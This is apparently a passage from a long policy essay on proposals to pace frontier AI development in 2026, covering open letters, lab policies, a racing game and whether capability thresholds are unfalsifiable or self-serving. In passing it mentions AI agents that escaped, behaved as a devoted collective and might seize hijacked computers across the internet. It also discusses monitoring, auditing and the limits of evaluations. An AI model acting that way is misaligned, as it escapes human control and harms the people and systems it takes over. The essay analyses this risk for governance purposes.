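A later letter from the same institute dropped the fixed period and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The letter gives more detail on when to lift the ban than on how to recognise the systems it covers.

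"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, came from inside the industry. A copy of the signature list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

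The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They said they feared that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. A post on the blog Noahpinion points out that their case depends on companies being close to fully automating AI research. A measure of how close companies are would have been a natural trigger for slowing down, but the signers didn't propose that or any other trigger.

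They would probably have struggled to agree on it. The wording was vague enough for both Dean Ball of OpenAI and Drake Thomas of Anthropic to sign. Ball wants a temporary slowdown to a pace that is still much faster than today's, which implies that a doubling in speed need not be a reason to slow down. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction at about 40%, and would use slower development for much more outside auditing and alignment research.

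Senator Bernie Sanders thought the time to stop had already come. In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, he quoted the companies' promises to stop at critical thresholds and demanded that they keep them. But in February Anthropic had dropped the promise he quoted, and OpenAI's framework let the company resume once it judged its safeguards adequate.

### Two essays and an accord

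In September, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the July statement. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) argues that confidence in safety must limit scaling. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards across the industry.

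Pachocki thinks people should slow down when they can no longer show that they understand and control what they are building. That fits the view that the gap between capability and safety matters more than speed, but he gives no number or test for when confidence is too low. He also thinks the need to build defences against dangerous AI is a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

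In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei relied more directly on speed. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. Together, these led him to fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, even if it was no more misaligned than the one in July.

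Amodei didn't say how much faster "drastically" meant, or what speed would be acceptable. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators could make a speed limit enforceable, but they don't slow progress by themselves. Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and he thought parts of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

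State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws also called for a joint agreement. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the labs to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the capability race. Checking whether that had happened would require comparing the two rates, but nobody has a unit for measuring progress on alignment.

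The agreement that companies did sign is much less about pace. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies, including Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, signed the White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main commitments as internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results.

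Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that later laws might make sense. None of these commitments specifies when a company should slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The outside audits could still matter because a later agreement on pace would need someone with access to the companies' records.

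### Why slowing down alone is hard

Companies often say they want to slow down but can't afford to do it alone. A small game shows how both can be true. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer slowing together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so they both race and get 1 each.

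The conclusion depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. A developer that wins the race may lose control of what it builds, so suppose the danger reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. A now prefers to slow if B does, and the remaining problem is trust. If A thinks B will slow with probability $p$, slowing is better when

$$3p > 2p + (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

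In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the situation is so dangerous that stopping is rational even for one lab, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. In the game, racing together would then be worse than slowing alone, with a payoff of, for example, -1 instead of 1. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

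OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026 and stayed at the frontier, which is some evidence that a company can lose a few weeks without falling behind. It doesn't show that either could stay at the frontier after slowing down for the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Even a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

Competition with China complicates any agreement between American companies. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In the game, Bessent assumes that $p$ is zero for China. Because of this competition, Amodei's plan includes talks with authoritarian governments, although he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult.

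### What a shared trigger would change

If the problem is trust, a trigger that everyone can observe would help a lot. Each company would know when its competitors' promises to slow down took effect, and would not have to guess whether a rival's pause was a real precaution or an excuse for a failed training run. That could raise $p$ above one half without changing anyone's preferences.

The companies would also have to share a measurement. Suppose two companies each check their own pace, and each has an independent 80% chance of noticing that it has crossed the threshold. If both cross it, both notice only 64% of the time. Another 32% of the time, only one notices, and if it keeps its promise it slows down alone, which is the outcome everyone wants to avoid. A single outside measurement would give both companies the same answer, even if that answer was sometimes wrong.

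A shared trigger doesn't solve the original prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains 1 by racing no matter what the other does. To deter racing, the expected penalty would have to be larger than that gain, so if auditors catch 60% of violations, the penalty itself must exceed about 1.7. The White House accord has no comparable penalty, and neither OpenAI's loss-based proposal nor the July statement specifies one.

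It also would not settle how long to slow down or what to do with the time. OpenAI could restart after finding and closing a gap in its network controls. But if companies slowed because progress had doubled in speed, they would still have to agree on which safety work had to catch up and who could declare that it had caught up.

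## Are the thresholds unfalsifiable or self-serving? The cases compared

Critics say AI thresholds are unfalsifiable, because no observation could show that a threshold is wrong or that AI hasn't reached it. They also say the thresholds are self-serving, because companies choose ones that suit them. These complaints are easy to confuse, and each fits some thresholds much better than others.

| Threshold | Measure | Number | Baseline | Who checks | What follows | Crossed? |
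|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute laws | Training FLOP | $10^{25}$ (EU), $10^{26}$ (California, New York) | None | Developers, then regulators | Testing and disclosure | Yes |
| 2023 open letter | "More powerful than GPT-4" | None | GPT-4 | Nobody | Six-month pause | Yes, but no leading developer paused |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold (2025) | Mostly tests of biological skill | A cutoff for each test | None | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Treated as crossed in May 2025 |
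| OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking | Judgement of hacking ability | None | None | OpenAI | Halt until safeguards are ready | Possibly, in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's rate threshold | Aggregate capabilities | 2 times | Pace without AI's help, and fastest past pace | Anthropic, with a partial check by METR | Some outside review, delay in rare cases | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's rate threshold | Time per model generation | 5 times, for several months | 2024 | OpenAI | Halt until safeguards are ready | Not declared |
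| Davidson's proposal | Software progress | 3 times | 2020 to 2023 | Developer, with outside approval of big decisions | Stop unless protections are strong | No developer has adopted it |
| Clymer and colleagues' Threshold One | Productivity lost without AI agents | As much as from losing half the technical staff | None | Developer | Better understanding and misuse detection | Probably, at Anthropic |
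| Hypothetical twofold rule on Epoch's index | Public benchmark scores | 2 times | Pace before April 2024 | Anyone | Nothing | On and off in 2025 |
| Pachocki's loss limit | Log-perplexity and other measures | Not set | None | Not settled | Wait for better monitoring | Not yet possible |

OpenAI's threshold for hacking is the only one of these thresholds that stopped any work, and OpenAI had decided only that Astra might have crossed it. The four rate thresholds each use a different baseline.

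The thresholds rarely combine a clear measurement with a serious consequence. Anyone can recompute the public index, but no developer has promised to act on it. OpenAI's rate threshold calls for a halt, but OpenAI hasn't defined the "model generation" it relies on. Davidson's proposal comes closest to combining the two, but no company has adopted it.

### Are they too vague to cross?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A threshold is a rule, so only the claim that AI has or hasn't crossed it can be true or false. People who call thresholds unfalsifiable may mean that the wording is too vague, that companies change the threshold when AI gets close to it, or that advocates treat every result as a reason for caution.

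Companies have declared that they crossed thresholds despite vague wording, as Anthropic did in November. The bigger problem is showing that AI has *not* crossed one. Suppose a threshold is at $T$ and a measurement is accurate to within a factor of $f$ in either direction. The result is conclusive only if it falls below $T/f$ or above $Tf$. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to an $f$ of about 1.37. With a threshold of two, any result between about 1.5 and 2.7 is inconclusive. If the pace of progress took a year to double, a developer would spend 11 months in that range.

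Anthropic had the same trouble with its level thresholds. When it explained version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

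A rule can work even if some results are inconclusive, as long as the company decides beforehand how to treat them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to assume the worst in such cases, but later versions mostly leave the decision to judgement. The complaint about vagueness therefore applies to Anthropic's current rule, though Anthropic could fix this by choosing a default. OpenAI's rate threshold needs more work because OpenAI hasn't defined the quantity to be measured, so nobody can estimate the error in measuring it.

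### Do companies move them when AI gets close?

Anthropic is the best test of this claim because it has published nine versions of its policy, most of them with explanations. These are some of the changes that mattered most, several of them from Anthropic's version history:

| Change | Circumstances | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late | Looser |
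| May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 | Looser |
| February 2026: no promise to pause alone, and no AI R&D-4 threshold | Two weeks after Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 was getting harder | Looser |
| April 2026: a trust overseeing the company's mission approves outside reviewers | No test result cited | Stricter |
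| July 2026: progress must also double the fastest past pace | Some estimates for Mythos Preview were already above two | Looser |

Four of the five changes gave Anthropic more freedom, and each of the four came when the old rule had just caused difficulty or might soon do so. Anthropic gave reasons for them, for example that a longer testing interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify extending the interval by three months.

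The rate threshold is a partial counterexample. Anthropic made it harder to cross in July and still announced in November that it had crossed the threshold. By then, however, crossing it no longer obliged Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop a state.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recounts that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had defended the policy's old conditions for pausing as very clear, and thought there was a substantial chance that they would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether they would. By April 2026, the market's probability was near zero.

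Still, some revision was unavoidable. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs, and left the requirements for much stronger models largely undefined. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the 2026 rewrite, argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments well. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

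Medical researchers register their main outcome and method of analysis before they see the data and record any later change, which helps distinguish honest revision from evasion. For an acceleration threshold, a developer would have to fix in advance the index, the models that count, the baseline dates, who does the calculation and the response to an unclear result. Otherwise it can choose whichever analysis it likes. If the pace of progress has doubled, but each of five reasonable analyses has an independent 30% chance of showing less than that, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. Real analyses share data, so the true figure would be lower, but three choices of break date for Mythos Preview gave ratios both above and below two.

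A developer that changes its rule could also publish the result under the old rule. By the summer, Anthropic had probably doubled the 2018 to 2024 pace, its original baseline. If it had reported both results in August, readers would have seen that its conclusion, "not yet twice as fast", depended partly on the new baseline.

### Does every result count as a reason for caution?

Some advocates of slowing down do seem to argue this way. If progress is fast, they say it is dangerous, and if the measurements are unclear, they say nobody can rule out danger. But evidence can't raise your confidence whichever way it turns out. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that AI research has entered a feedback loop. You expect a measured doubling 70% of the time if it has and 20% of the time if it hasn't. A measured doubling should then raise your estimate to

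$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.2}=70\%$$

and a slower result should lower it to 20%. Anyone who became more worried after METR's November report should have been prepared to become less worried if METR had found no speedup.

METR's result could easily have gone the other way, since several forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup. The best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Such a slowdown would have been good evidence for waiting.

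Negative results have also affected decisions under an existing policy. Claude Sonnet 4 scored low enough on Anthropic's weapons tests to stay at the lower safety level.

Other predictions are harder to refute. In August, Mowshowitz quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whose trend line through model release dates implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Hammond questioned whether daily releases made sense, but also suspected that most new models would be private by then. If so, an outsider who saw no daily releases couldn't tell whether the prediction had failed.

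Critics of the companies can be vague too. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Mowshowitz pledged to admit error if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Anthropic later delayed training by at least six weeks, but it is unclear whether that counts as "extended" because Mowshowitz hadn't specified a length.

Favouring caution after either result can also be reasonable. In the example above, someone who would slow AI at any risk over 10% would do so at both 20% and 70%. But then the measurement doesn't affect their decision, and they should say that they want a slowdown whatever the speed of progress.

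### Do thresholds protect large companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to benefit established companies. He thought the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The general worry is sensible, since a large company can hire people to handle compliance and a small one often can't.

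The laws on compute give limited support to the claim that the thresholds are self-serving, because California's compute and revenue thresholds exempt most start-ups, and the lower threshold that Anthropic proposed would probably cover more of its own models.

Sacks's objection would be stronger against a speed limit, because a speed limit favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Suppose the leading company scores 160 on a capability index and a competitor scores 150. If both may gain at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay a year ahead for as long as the limit lasts. If capability is instead capped at 165 for both, the competitor can catch up.

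The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI have no sound basis, because there are no past cases of human extinction by AI to count and no tested theory from which to derive the odds. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that progress becomes catastrophic at twice its normal speed, but a much weaker objection to measuring the speed or using a doubling as a reason to investigate.

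### Or do they let companies build for too long?

Others think thresholds are too lenient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts that tests can provide enough assurance. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. If they are right, a developer that waits for a test to show that a model has crossed a threshold will sometimes stop too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical.

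Habryka objects to what companies gain in the meantime. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he thinks this gave them social licence to work there. Mowshowitz similarly says that many people who worried about AI accepted that Anthropic could keep building because it had promised to stop if it couldn't meet its conditions. Ruben Bloom, also quoted there, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Anthropic later did push it, and the safety policy became the new reassurance.

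This seems to me the stronger of the two criticisms of motive, since critics did hold back, partly because of a promise that Anthropic later withdrew. But the thresholds led to more safeguards, even though they didn't slow development. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers against weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

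### Which measures suit the company proposing them?

Anthropic's reports that AI is speeding up AI research describe a risk under a safety policy, but they also give investors a reason to buy shares. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic released these unaudited figures days after filing to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan.

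The direction of the bias can therefore change. While crossing the rate threshold would have required very expensive security, Anthropic had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Once the consequences were mild, that reason was weaker, and a high figure could help attract investors. But a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, so the November announcement doesn't prove that Anthropic was advertising.

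The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Coding is one of Anthropic's strengths, so its index may show faster progress. That helps with investors but would hurt Anthropic if a regulator used the index to limit its speed. Todd also considers coding more relevant to a feedback loop, so Anthropic's index may be better for detecting one, even if it favors the company.

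OpenAI and Anthropic also have interests in the argument over pretraining loss. A loss limit would leave OpenAI free to use reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly, so the limit could soon restrict it too. Kaplan has a reason to oppose a common limit, because Anthropic might be the first to reach it. His objection that developers could game the measure is still sound, and an auditor could test it without knowing why he raised it.

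### What a motive is evidence of

A motive doesn't make a threshold wrong, but it matters when outsiders have to take a company's word. Compare a neutral evaluator with a company that would rather not cross its threshold:

| Chance of reporting "not crossed" | Neutral evaluator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| If AI has not crossed | 90% | 95% |
| If AI has crossed | 20% | 60% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the two reports deserve different weight. The neutral evaluator is 4.5 times as likely to report "not crossed" when the threshold has not been crossed as when it has. For the company, the ratio is only about 1.6. Each is eight times as likely to report "crossed" when the threshold has been crossed as when it has not. A report of "not crossed" from a company with something to lose is therefore weak evidence, but its report of "crossed" can be as strong as a neutral evaluator's.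 That report is weaker evidence if the company benefits from making it.

Outside measurement at Anthropic has become more independent. The company could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' October review, but could only redact evidence from METR's November assessment. METR, quoted by Brinsa, said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The trust that approves outside reviewers is a further check, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. An evaluator would be more independent if the company could not choose it.

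### "There's no fire alarm"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, raised a deeper objection in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

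Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent for AI that matches people's general abilities. Experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is, even when they are about to make it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. When Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, only two of them answered, after a silence.

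The events of 2026 support much of this. There were many warning signs, including escaped agents, a letter from more than 1,000 employees and METR's measurement. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack. Others saw the same evidence and rejected a pause. In August, before METR's report, thezvi had already written that "high level fire alarms" had not led to much coordination.

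The best reply is that an acceleration threshold could work as an alarm if people agreed to act on it, even if nobody can prove that two is the right number. A smoke detector's exact setting is also partly a convention, and the detector is useful because everyone in the building has agreed to leave when it sounds. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that this mostly hadn't worked, because its own uncertainty made the case too weak. But those companies and governments had never agreed to act on Anthropic's thresholds, so its experience doesn't show whether a shared threshold would work.

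An agreement can make people respond to an alarm, but it can't ensure that the alarm goes off before the danger. AI developers lack the long record of past fires that engineers use to decide where to set a detector. They should also expect false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a dangerous acceleration, and the alarm detects 90% of these but also goes off in 10% of safe years. Only about a third of alarms would then be real. That would be tolerable if each alarm led to an audit of a few weeks, but much harder to defend if each led to a halt of several years.
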